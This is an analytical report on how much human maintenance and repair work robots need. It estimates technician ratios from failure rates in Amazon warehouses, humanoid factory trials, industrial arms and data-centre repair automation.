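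The other remaining work is routine operation that robots cannot yet do well. At Tracy, people deal with damaged or mislabelled goods and pack trailers tightly. People also load the trucks at Amazon's warehouse in Wilmington, Delaware, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. Amazon is working on automating this too. *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal project to build delivery stations with trays that put packages in the right order for loading a vehicle. If it succeeds, maintenance will make up a larger share of the remaining work.

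### How often the arms fail

Stowing means putting newly arrived goods onto storage shelves. Amazon's shelves are fabric bookcases with elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out, and people stow goods in them by hand more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes a robot Amazon built for the job. One machine pulls the bands aside while an arm pushes the contents of a compartment over with a thin metal plank and feeds the new item into the gap.

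Hudson and colleagues ran the robots in a working warehouse, and human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Work left for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot stows the item correctly | 85.86% | None |
| The robot cannot fit the item in but keeps hold of it | 9.31% | None, as the item goes back in the queue |
| An item falls on the floor | 3.77% | Pick it up and check it |
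| Other defects, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% | Put it right |
| The robot damages an item | 0.24% | Take it out of stock |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. At that speed, each robot would drop or damage about ten items an hour.

These errors could use up much of the labour that the robots save. One person checks incoming items and feeds three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, or 2.8 times what a person can stow by hand. The three robots also drop or damage about 31 items an hour. If each of these items takes one minute to deal with, the output per hour of human work falls to about 440 items. If each takes three minutes, it falls to about 260, barely more than a person can stow by hand. People drop things too, so this comparison somewhat understates the robots' advantage, but it also leaves out the technicians'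 labour.

Errors of this kind should become rarer, because engineers can work on many of the causes, such as an elastic band that stays in the way and flings the item back out. Hudson and colleagues want to cut the share of harmless failures from 9 per cent to 3 per cent, and write that expanding the system will require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects. Amazon has continued to use stowing robots since then. QOSHE's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, describes a large system of them at work in Garner, North Carolina.

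Hudson and colleagues' data on dropped items help to estimate how much tidying up the robots create, but they are much less useful for estimating how many technicians the robots need, because dropped items are not breakdowns. Hudson and colleagues also require the system to run without jams and restarts that need a person, but they report no rate for these.

The published data on picking (taking items out of a pile or off a shelf) have the same limitation. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, trained a model on hundreds of thousands of picks by Amazon's suction arms, about one in twelve of which had failed. An arm that loses its grip can often try again, so a person has to step in on at most one pick in twelve, and probably far fewer. But a single failure can make a lot of work. Church, in *No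 Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, mentions a video from Amazon engineers' weekly review of robot mistakes in which a robot takes a shampoo bottle from a shelf and ten others fall out.

Better software can reduce these failures without changing the machinery. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested a model that adjusts where an arm like Robin grips a package and which suction cups it uses. It reduced failed picks by 20 per cent over more than two million picks in test cells. Improvements like this leave fewer faults to clear but do little about worn motors and torn suction cups, so technicians' hours will probably fall more slowly than those of the workers who clear the faults.

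A robot that works may still be withdrawn from service. In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated arms that combined three workstations in one. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, Greenawalt (2025) reported that at a test site in South Carolina it could already handle about 75 per cent of the types of item Amazon stores. AI and simulation had helped engineers to develop it in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems. On 25 February 2026 Amazon updated the announcement to say that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

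Amazon gave no reason in the note, so the withdrawal could reflect breakdowns, cost or a better design. Whatever the reason, forecasters should not count a robot as part of the workforce just because a company has announced it. Faster development could even add to human work for a time, because a company that can design a new robot every year will have more machines to install and remove.

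## Turning robot failure rates into hours of human work

Amazon's figures show how many technicians the company employs, but not how that number would change if its robots broke down half as often. Forecasters can estimate this change from failure rates. They can use the same method for humanoid robots, which have two arms and roughly human proportions, and which factories have only begun to try.

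### The hours each robot needs

Human work on a robot comes from failures and from scheduled servicing. The robot's running hours in a year, divided by its MTBF, give the number of failures. Each failure takes some hands-on labour, and servicing adds a roughly fixed amount:

Human hours per robot per year = (running hours ÷ MTBF) × labour hours per failure + servicing hours

A technician's working hours in a year, divided by this total, give the technician ratio.

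Suppose a robot runs 8,000 hours a year, which is nearly round the clock, and each failure takes two hours of labour to fix. A technician has 1,600 hours a year for repairs, after training and paperwork. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the robot fails eight times a year and needs 16 hours of repair, so one technician can look after 100 robots. With an MTBF of 50 hours, it fails 160 times and needs 320 hours, so one technician can look after only five.

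That leaves out servicing. The robot maker ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* describes the conventional schedule as one service a year, or one every 20,000 operating hours, however hard the robot has worked. If a service takes eight hours, the ratios become:

| MTBF (hours) | Failures a year | Robots per technician, repairs only | Robots per technician, with servicing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
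| 50 | 160 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 67 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 500 | 143 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 | 182 |

Once failures are rare, servicing takes most of the hours. In the last row it takes nine tenths of them, so making the robot even more reliable would save almost nothing. ABB's alternative is to service each robot according to data on its own wear, which reduces the servicing hours.

Averages can also hide small jobs. If a robot needs one minute of help every running hour, it needs 133 hours of help a year, compared with 16 hours for the eight two-hour repairs. It is safer to give each kind of failure its own MTBF and labour time, then add up the results.

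The ratios are upper limits, because technicians also walk to the machine and wait for parts or for something to break. Ten robots with an MTBF of 1,000 hours need 160 hours of repair a year, a tenth of one technician's time. But an owner who wants someone available at all hours has to employ about five people. Large sites spread this cost over more robots, and some owners avoid it by leaving a stopped machine until morning, as Fabco-Air sometimes does with its lathes.

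### From success rates to interventions

Companies that test humanoids usually publish a success rate per task rather than a mean time between failures (MTBF). The number of failures per shift can be calculated from the success rate and the cycle time.

In March 2026 Xiaomi reported that humanoid robots in its car factory had fitted self-tapping nuts on both sides at once in 90.2 per cent of attempts and met the target of 76 seconds per cycle, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* traces the figures to a company statement on Weibo, a Chinese social network. At that speed an eight-hour shift has room for about 379 cycles, and a 9.8 per cent failure rate would mean about 37 failures.

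The trial lasted only three hours, or about 142 cycles, so the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent. That would mean between 19 and 57 failures a shift. Xiaomi also did not report how many failures needed a person. If each one took someone three minutes, the station would need nearly two hours of human work per shift at the middle of that range. If the robots usually tried again by themselves, it would need very little.

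By July the success rate had reached 98 per cent, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026), which cited the Chinese outlet Jiemian. At the same cycle time, failures would drop from 37 a shift to about eight, compared with four for a person. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi gave no cycle time, uptime or number of parts with the 98 per cent figure. The success rate was 90 per cent for two newly added tasks, sorting side panels and folding parts bins. If a factory keeps giving its robots new tasks, some robots may therefore continue to fail often.

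AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, announced on 14 April that its G2 robots were loading tablets into test equipment at a factory in Nanchang owned by the manufacturer Longcheer. The release on AGIBOT's website gives a success rate of "over 99%" and an output of about 3,000 units per shift, so there could be up to 30 failures per shift. The version carried by the news agency AAP gives a success rate of "over 99.9%", which would mean up to three.

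The throughput figures don't fit a single robot either. An operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, so a robot can do at most about 190 an hour, but AGIBOT reports up to 310 units an hour. Two robots could manage that, or one that handled two tablets at a time. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, which is also too fast for one robot at the stated cycle time. These figures can't be converted into failures per robot without knowing how many robots were running.

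Zero errors in 2,283 tasks is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 760, or four per 3,000 tasks. This estimate uses the standard rule of thumb that a run of *n* successes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*.

AGIBOT's release also reports a "downtime loss below 4%" over 140 hours of operation. If downtime were 4 per cent, and one person worked on the robot for all of it, the robot would need 320 hours of labour per 8,000 running hours. A robot with an MTBF of 50 hours needs the same amount, so a very high success rate per task does not guarantee a high technician ratio.

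### Six days on camera

AGIBOT published better evidence in June, when it streamed its robots working in the same factory for six days. AGIBOT (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which implies about six failures. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that eight robots ran 24 hours a day. The 24-hour figure must be wrong, since 64 hours over six days is about 11 hours a day, which matches the 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. working day given in Zhang's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (2026).

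If all eight robots worked throughout, they ran for about 512 robot-hours and failed at a task roughly once every 80 hours. At that rate, a robot running 8,000 hours a year would fail 100 times. The number of technicians needed depends almost entirely on how long each failure takes to fix. In one failure Zhang describes, a robot lost communication with a test machine, two tablets ended up stacked, and a person had to step in. The robot switched to another station and was working again about two minutes later. One technician could cover about 480 robots if every failure took two minutes of labour, but only eight if every failure took two hours.

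### Trials at BMW and Siemens

The longest humanoid trial with published running hours took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The American company Figure used its second-generation robot, Figure 02, to place sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports an 11-month deployment, with more than 1,250 hours of running time and over 90,000 parts loaded. A BMW Group press release covers a much shorter trial run, probably an early stage of the project.

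Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99 per cent of cycles, and no interventions (a person pausing or resetting the robot) during a shift. It published the targets but not the results. At three parts a cycle, the total of 90,000 parts works out to 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. The robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, or it may have been slower than the target.

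A robot could also meet the targets and still leave work for people. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that just met the accuracy target could misplace parts four times a shift. If the robot couldn't correct these mistakes itself, someone would have to correct them without pausing it, and Figure's definition would not count that work as an intervention.

Figure says the forearm failed most. It was tightly packed and hard to cool, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed that board and the moving cables from the next model. The company describes hardware failures as "minimal" without giving a number. Ten failures would mean an MTBF of 125 hours, and two would mean 625. With the two-hour repairs assumed earlier, and no servicing, one technician could cover 12 robots in the first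 case and 62 in the second.

A wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid spent two weeks moving plastic crates from a stack to a conveyor at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. According to a Humanoid announcement of 15 January 2026, cited in Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026), the robot made 60 moves an hour, had a success rate above 90 per cent and uptime of more than eight hours, and ran autonomously for more than 30 minutes at a stretch.

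The 30-minute figure is the most useful one for estimating human work, but Siemens (2026) left it out of a press release in April. The Next Web (2026) then reported that the robot had handled crates autonomously for over eight hours. Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates, robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* instead gives eight hours as the robot's daily operating time, which could include any number of interventions. If the robot needed help every half hour, it would need 16 interventions in an eight-hour shift. At a 90 per cent success rate, 48 moves would fail in the same shift.

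| Trial | First publication | Failures per shift | What the company did not report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi, fitting nuts | Statement on Weibo, March 2026 | About 37 | How many needed a person |
| AGIBOT, April | Company release, 14 April 2026 | Up to 30, or up to 3 | Number of robots |
| AGIBOT, June | Company release, 29 June 2026 | About 1 among eight robots | Engineers' hours, hardware repairs |
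| Figure at BMW | Figure's own report | Unknown | Success rate, interventions, number of breakdowns |
| Humanoid at Siemens | Humanoid, 15 January 2026 | Up to 48 | Interventions, breakdowns |

### Industrial arms

Industrial arms have a longer record. For his doctoral thesis at Imperial College, *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, Jones (1986) logged every stoppage in robot systems at four companies. Over about 64,000 robot-hours he counted 185 failures of the robots themselves, a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 347 hours. The MTBF of the six systems ranged from 36 hours, for a pair of hydraulic robots, to 1,887 hours. A Japanese survey that Jones quotes found that three quarters of robots had an MTBF of 1,000 hours or less.

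Jones also logged about 5,600 stoppages in all, thirty for each robot failure. Most had other causes, such as worn tools, badly fitting parts and faults in the surrounding equipment. If technicians handled only the robot failures, at two hours of labour each, one technician could cover about 35 robots. But all the stoppages caused about 150 hours of downtime per 8,000 robot-hours, and if one technician had to work throughout that downtime, each could cover only 11 robots.

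The average stoppage lasted seven to nine minutes in two large systems with experienced staff and a layout that made recovery easy. Two other factories averaged 24 and 31 minutes.

More recent studies found the arms themselves far more reliable than this. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) used seven years of failure records from a car plant and found that its robots had between a 15 and a 62 per cent chance of running 10,000 hours without failing. At a constant failure rate, that implies an MTBF of about 5,300 hours for the worst robot and 21,000 for the best. *Replacement model for robots in automotive assembly plant* (Majid, Fudzin and Mokhtar, 2016) found an MTBF of 5,280 hours for its worst robot, with an availability of 99.41 per cent. That implies about 31 hours from failure to restoration, though the hands-on labour was probably only part of that.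 *Study on robots failures in automotive painting line* (Majid and Fudzin, 2017) found that the main cause of failure was the servo motors, which move the joints.

Robot makers claim an even higher MTBF, between 40,000 and 100,000 hours, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). *Predictive Monitoring of Welding Robots*, by the monitoring software supplier Predictronics, describes a car-parts company with over 300 robots and 25 to 30 motor failures a year. If those robots ran 6,000 hours a year, the MTBF would be between 60,000 and 72,000 hours, but counting every other kind of failure would lower that figure.

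The cell around the arm stops far more often than the arm itself. Sickler, whose company sold monitoring systems for robot cells, cites data from more than 400 factories in which cells ran for an average of 87 minutes before stopping. Four fifths of the problems were outside the robot, in conveyors, sensors and similar equipment, and most of those took no more than 12 minutes to fix.

Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, found a similar pattern in one welding cell at a car-parts supplier. Of 460 maintenance faults in three years, only 50 involved a stuck robot. Problems with water (95) and with dressing the welding tips (80) were more common. The cell was available only 70 to 72 per cent of the time, when the company needed 97 per cent. The listed downtime, about 77 hours over three years, is much too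 small to explain that shortfall, so the fault counts are more useful than the downtime figures.

There is less failure data on mobile robots, which drive or walk instead of standing in a fixed place. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015) cites a 2005 study by Carlson and Murphy of how unmanned ground vehicles break down in the field, along with work on rescue robots in mines. Rubble and mine tunnels are much harder on a machine than a factory floor, so failure rates from that work would probably overstate how much upkeep a warehouse robot needs. *Results of the Survey* (2017) asked people who work with robots for the mean time between failures of their systems, partly because measured failure rates are "rarely available".

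### How estimates go wrong

The answers to that survey fell into two clusters, one with higher MTBFs than the other, possibly because some people counted idle time although the question told them not to. The survey data are not enough to confirm this. A robot that runs 2,000 hours a year and fails four times has an MTBF of 500 hours, but counting all 8,760 hours in the year would raise the figure to 2,190.

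Short trials can also give misleading failure rates. A part with an MTBF of 5,000 hours has about a four-in-five chance of finishing a 1,250-hour trial without failing. A short trial can also overstate the rate if it includes a cluster of faults. Jones recorded 51 faults in the power supplies of two hydraulic robots, and 31 of them happened to one robot in less than a week.

Staff from the robot's maker may do much of the work during a trial without appearing in the results. Zhang reports that a joint engineering team in Nanchang had resolved about 60 problems since the robots arrived on a secondary line in December 2025. These included commands that got lost between machines and faulty sensor readings that made robots collide. Longcheer's robotics manager, Li Long, told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application.

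The size of the team is unknown, but even one person would change the estimate. If a single engineer had watched the eight robots for the whole livestream, every eight robot-hours would have taken one hour of human work. Over a year of 8,000 running hours, each robot would need 1,000 hours of an engineer's time, so a full-time engineer could cover fewer than two robots. Companies can withdraw this support as the robots improve, but a success rate achieved with engineers standing by doesn't show how the robots would perform without them.

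Wear is harder to see in a trial because it comes late in a machine's life. Engineers describe failure rates over that life as a bathtub curve, high at first as manufacturing faults show up, low for years, then rising as parts wear out. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026) tracked the effort of each joint in 21 robots from a car maker's fleet of about 5,000 for up to three years, and five had a confirmed mechanical failure. The researchers picked the sample, so five in 21 is not a failure rate. The study did need years of records to follow robots until they broke down. No published humanoid trial has lasted that long, and Figure began retiring Figure 02 after the BMW deployment. *Fault data screening and failure rate prediction framework-based bathtub curve* gives a method for predicting the curve, but it depends on past failure data and so does not work for new products.

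A robot's failures may also cost much more than the labour of fixing them. If a line needs all 40 of its robots and each has an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the line stops every 25 hours on average. The repair work is the same as for 40 separate robots, but each failure idles the whole line. Owners therefore keep technicians nearby, and the formula leaves out the time the technicians spend waiting. Li likewise said that one malfunctioning humanoid can disrupt a production line with dozens of workers.

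Duplicate equipment reduces this problem. *Reliability Analysis for Parallel-Serial Robots in Automotive Assembly Plant* examined two groups of painting robots, each of which stopped if any robot in it failed. Their chances of running 5,000 hours without a stop were 2.9 and 11.9 per cent. Running the groups in parallel, so that either could keep the line going, raised the chance only to 14.5 per cent. It helped more by letting technicians repair one group while the other kept working, which makes repairs less urgent.

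### How fast reliability has grown

The electric robots in Jones's study had an MTBF of about 520 hours. About 25 to 30 years later, the painting robots of the 2010s had MTBFs of 5,300 to 21,000 hours, or 10 to 40 times as long. MTBF therefore doubled about every five to nine years. This is a rough estimate, because the studies cover different jobs and may count failures differently. The makers' claims imply faster growth, but they don't come from comparable field records.

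If humanoids improved at the same pace, a model that broke down every 500 hours would take 17 to 30 years to reach 5,000 hours. Their design makes them harder to improve in one respect, because each extra joint can fail. If a six-jointed arm has an MTBF of 20,000 hours and all its failures come from the joints, a humanoid with thirty equally reliable joints would have an MTBF of 4,000 hours.

There are also good reasons to expect faster progress. Many failures in the humanoid trials were perception or control errors, which software can correct across a whole fleet at once. Xiaomi cut its failure rate from 9.8 to 2 per cent in four months. Hardware design is speeding up too. According to a Siemens press release, the company Humanoid used simulation to build its prototype in seven months, compared with a typical 18 to 24.

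Large fleets also make testing faster. Showing that a robot has an MTBF of at least 20,000 hours takes about 60,000 robot-hours without a failure, by the same rule of three. A hundred robots running day and night would reach that total in 25 days, and AGIBOT alone has built 15,000. But each robot would have run for only 25 days, so the test wouldn't show whether its gearboxes last three years. To learn that, engineers would have to wait three years or find a way to reproduce the wear faster on a test rig or in simulation.

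## How much repair work machines can take over

Engineers can reduce the human labour needed per failure by automating part of the repair, and some parts are much easier to automate than others.

A repair has seven steps: notice the fault, diagnose it, travel to the machine, reach the faulty part, remove it, fit a replacement and test the result. Where equipment has plenty of sensors, software already does most of the noticing, diagnosing and testing. People do nearly everything else. *Maintenance automation* (Friedrich, Gulde and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier research, found that people still correct most faults. Maintenance robots work mainly in places that are hard for people to reach, such as sewers and power lines, and those in process plants mostly do inspections.

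Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run cloud services and AI, make a good case study. Their operators have published details of how repairs work, and the equipment is valuable enough to justify experiments with automated repair.

### Noticing and diagnosing

Most data centre equipment reports its own faults. When a server or network link malfunctions, software opens a ticket describing the fault and its location, and a technician goes to fix it, according to Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a paper from Microsoft Research. Robots can also look for problems. Fortune (2026) reports that four-legged robots now patrol data centres, and that Boston Dynamics, which makes one called Spot, sees high demand from AI companies. Meta is testing a wheeled inventory robot on failure inspections, but tbreak reports that its camera cannot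 tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still do some of the checks.

Problems are harder to detect where equipment does not monitor its surroundings. Automated laboratories can run experiments without anyone handling the samples, but people still restock them, clean up and deal with problems such as bubbles in a pipette, because most of the systems cannot recognise the state of the laboratory (Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues, 2025, *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*).

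AI now does much of the diagnosis that used to take a lot of a technician's skill. At Google, technicians and engineers once decided for themselves what to try, and engineers later wrote hundreds of rules to make those decisions. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that has begun to replace the rules on six types of AI machine. The network uses test results, error messages and a map of how the machine's parts connect to estimate the probability that each part is faulty.

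The map helps because the same symptom can have different causes. Suppose two GPUs, the chips that do the AI calculations, stop responding. If both depend on the same internal connection, that connection is probably at fault. If they use separate connections, the fault is more likely in the GPUs or the board that holds them.

Wen and colleagues randomly assigned machines to HardwareDx or to the old rules. HardwareDx cut the average repair time by 18.3 per cent on servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs and by 16.1 per cent on machines with Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The GPU result comes from only 225 repairs, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 per cent. The TPU result is much more certain because it comes from 2,567 repairs.

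Manual diagnosis fell more sharply than repair time. On the GPU servers, the share of cases that software could diagnose rose from 83.1 to 93.9 per cent, so the cases left for people fell by nearly two thirds. On the TPU machines, the share rose from 72.9 to 82.8 per cent, which left people with about a third fewer cases.

Technicians still do every physical repair that HardwareDx prescribes. AI increasingly directs their work, and companies may be able to hire less experienced people for it. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) quotes a complaint that managers "no longer want people who can think independently".

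### Where the hours go

Service companies often judge their work by the first-time fix rate, the share of faults fixed on the first visit. Many of the published figures come from firms that sell software meant to raise it. The research on data centres does not give a rate, but in the repairs it describes, hands-on work takes up very little of the time.

Hong and colleagues report that physical repairs usually take days, while the most urgent take hours. Network faults often need several attempts because the cause is hard to identify. At Google, a failed machine goes through many hours of tests, waits even longer for a technician, and then goes through the tests again. If it fails, the cycle starts over. A wrong first diagnosis adds another wait and another round of tests, so better diagnosis shortens repairs even if nobody works faster.

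The idle time can cost far more than the labour. If an eight-GPU server that earns $20 an hour stands idle for two days with a fault that a technician on $50 an hour can fix in ten minutes, the owner loses $960 of income and pays about $8 for the work. A robot already beside the rack could be worth buying even if each of its repairs cost several times as much as the technician's. Hiring more technicians would also shorten the wait, so a robot has to be better value than extra staff too.

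A small staff may be enough to keep a very large site running. According to research cited by Wen and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 15 to 18 minutes, or 80 to 96 a day. If every failure took an hour of hands-on work, about 20 full-time technicians could keep up, and many failures need no hands-on work. But one failed machine can halt a training job running on thousands of others, so the site would have a very strong economic need for those 20 people.

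Some faults can be fixed with nobody on site. Restarting a machine may be enough, and Meta has a simple device that remotely presses the power button on small computers. Hardware faults are harder to fix remotely. When several GPUs had stopped responding, HardwareDx recommended a software fix in only 8.5 per cent of cases.

### Microsoft's repair ladder

Hong and colleagues adapted the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars to describe how far a data centre has automated its repairs:

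- Level 0: technicians do everything by hand.
- Level 1: technicians operate devices that help them.
- Level 2: robots do particular tasks while a person supervises or controls them remotely.
- Level 3: robots do whole tasks from start to finish with limited supervision.
- Level 4: robots do every repair without supervision, and nobody needs to enter the halls.

The scale covers only physical work, so a data centre with excellent diagnostic software can still be at level 0. Hong and colleagues were working between levels 2 and 3 in 2024. They expected automating repairs across an entire data centre to take many years, but thought the later levels would be easier to reach than level 2.

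They started with network links. A longer link consists of a fibre-optic cable with a transceiver at each end, a small plug-in device that converts electrical signals to light and back. When a link fails or keeps losing data, technicians begin with the easiest fix and move on to a harder one if the fault returns:

| Fix | What it involves | Microsoft's prototypes in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reseat | Pull the transceiver out, wait a few seconds and push it back in | Can do it |
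| Clean | Separate the cable from the transceiver, then inspect and clean both | Can do it, but call a person if a part stays dirty |
| Replace the transceiver | Fit a new one and clean the connection | Possible if the robot carries spares |
| Replace the cable | Lay new fibre in the channels beside and above the racks | Not attempted |
| Replace the network card or switch | Take out and refit a larger unit | Not attempted |

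Reseating works surprisingly often. It restarts the transceiver, and it may improve an electrical contact that has corroded.

One prototype is an arm with a slim gripper that slides between the cables, eases them apart and holds the transceiver without pressing on the fibre. The other is a cleaning unit that detaches the cable, photographs the ends of the fibres, cleans any that fail inspection and puts everything back together. It can inspect a cable with eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and the whole job takes a few minutes. The hardest problems were the density of the cables and the variety of the parts, since a large data centre may contain tens of different transceiver designs.

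The prototypes handle the most common repairs, but those are also the quickest. In a hypothetical example, reseating fixes 60 of every 100 failed links, cleaning fixes 24 more, and the other 16 need new parts.

| Fix | Links that need it | Hands-on minutes each | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reseat | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Clean | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| Replace parts | 16 | 120 | 1,920 |

If robots did all the reseating and cleaning, technicians would make 16 visits instead of 156, a cut of 90 per cent, but their hands-on time would fall by only 36 per cent. If walking, fetching tools and filling in records took another 20 minutes per visit, their total time would fall by 64 per cent. Robots could therefore fix 84 per cent of a company's failed links and still leave its technicians with more than a third of their old workload.

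Robots might also prevent some failures. Technicians who push cables aside to reach one part can disturb nearby links. A robot could report in advance which cables it will touch, so that software can move traffic off them. Data centres do little preventive work on hardware today because it takes labour and risks causing new faults. Robots with time to spare could do more of it, for example by reseating every transceiver on a switch after several have had problems.

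The robots will need repairs too, and Hong and colleagues say they want to avoid turning data centre technicians into robot technicians. They favour small machines with shared parts, which are cheaper to build and easier to fix.

### Meta's trials

Meta has tried several robots in its data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, reports that a pair of two-armed machines from Watney Robotics have been doing cabling work at Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that switches servers off and on. At its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots are reseating components. Techstrong IT describes these as four-wheeled machines with six-axis arms.

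More than a year into the Altoona trial, the robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision, which puts them at about level 2 on Microsoft's scale. Meta's inventory robots, which are already in regular use, can struggle with corners and cables as they travel. Some machines lose working time to recharging, and people have to move some of them between buildings.

Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not ready for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which AI companies buy for their largest clusters. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

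One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80 per cent of the workload in some roles. This is a guess about a system that does not yet work well enough, but cable swapping is the right task to work on. Microsoft's prototypes did not replace cables, so a robot that could do it reliably would add more than another robot that reseats parts. Outsiders cannot tell how close Watney's machines are to this without success rates or a count of interventions. Meta still says it needs more skilled workers, and has started programmes to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work.

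### Repair, swap or scrap

Owners can often avoid the difficult part of a repair by replacing more of the machine. A technician can repair a fault in place, swap the module that contains it, or scrap the whole machine. Swapping a module takes less time and skill than repairing it in place, and it moves the fine work to a bench, where a person or robot has more room and better light. Google already relies heavily on swapping. Each of its AI machines has over 100 replaceable parts, and the standard plan for a faulty processor is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard.

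The price of a replacement sets a limit on what a human repair is worth. Imagine that the drive unit of a conveyor fails. A technician can repair it in four hours, a robot can swap the unit in half an hour, or the owner can buy a new conveyor section:

| | Repair in place | Robot swaps the drive | New conveyor section |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts and equipment, less the value of what comes out | $50 | $750 | $1,650 |
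| Lost output | $200 | $25 | $100 |
| Robot or installation crew | None | $75 | $300 |
| Total before the technician's pay | $250 | $850 | $2,050 |
| Technician's hours | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At $50 an hour, the technician's repair costs $450, the cheapest option. If technicians became scarce, their pay could rise to $150 an hour before the owner switched to the robot, because the repair would then cost $250 plus four hours at $150, or $850, the same as using the robot. If no robot could do the swap, their pay could rise to $450 an hour before the owner chose a new conveyor section instead.

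Cheaper manufacturing lowers this limit even if repair robots do not improve. If the net cost of a drive unit fell from $750 to $350, the most a technician could charge for repairing one would fall from $150 an hour to $50. If a person had to do the swap, it would take half an hour of labour, compared with four hours for the repair.

The price of a replacement limits what an owner will pay for a repair only if a replacement is available. If a drive is out of production, or its maker has a two-year waiting list, the owner may pay a technician almost any amount up to the value of the lost output. During a rapid build-out of automated factories, when many buyers want the same parts, people who can keep old machines running could become more valuable for a while.

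Sometimes the cheapest choice is to leave a broken part in place and switch to a spare. Many cloud services do this, but it suits AI clusters less well. Hong and colleagues consider a spare for every network link between GPUs impractical because of its cost and energy use.

### Equipment designed for robot repair

Designers can also make the repair itself easier for a robot. The end of a transceiver that plugs into the switch is standardised, but the end that people grip varies in shape, stiffness, material and colour. Hong and colleagues want manufacturers to reduce this variety. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, has designed a server rack with no cables for a robot to unplug or push aside.

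Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, works out what it would take for robots to service a data centre in space, where a technician's visit would be extremely expensive. The hypothetical cluster uses one megawatt of computing power, split among 200 cartridges that robots can pull out and replace. Turyshev estimates that the robots would carry out about 400 standard operations a year, of which only about 70 would deal with parts that had failed or worn out. The rest would be planned replacements of ageing or outdated hardware.

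The work would take 560 to 700 robot-hours a year, or roughly an hour and a half per operation. A person working at the same speed would need less than half of a full-time job to look after a megawatt.

Turyshev calculates that robots should need outside help with no more than about one operation in 1,000, after trying again, changing tools or sending in another robot. At that rate a one-megawatt cluster would need help about once every two and a half years and a one-gigawatt cluster about 400 times a year, so the target for large clusters is closer to one in 10,000. Even so, Turyshev finds that a permanent human crew might start to pay for itself somewhere between several hundred megawatts and a gigawatt. On Earth, where a technician can drive to the site, owners could accept a much higher rate of failed robot repairs and would have less reason to eliminate the last few.

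Laboratory robots have failed far more often than once in 1,000 attempts. Friedrich and colleagues built a single-arm system that plans a repair from a digital model of the parts and camera images, then carries it out unaided. To exchange a valve, it undid two screws and an air hose, took out the valve and reassembled everything in about nine minutes. It succeeded in four of five runs at this task, and in 17 of 20 runs across four different tasks. Two of the three failures happened when it tried to pick up a screw it had put down. They submitted the work in 2022, so newer systems may well do better.

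### What resists automation

Redesigning equipment for robots doesn't help with machines already in place. If equipment lasts 20 years and every new machine from tomorrow were easy for robots to service, about half of the old stock would still be running in ten years. Servers replaced every five years would all be gone by then. Data centres could therefore change over much faster than waterworks or chemical plants.

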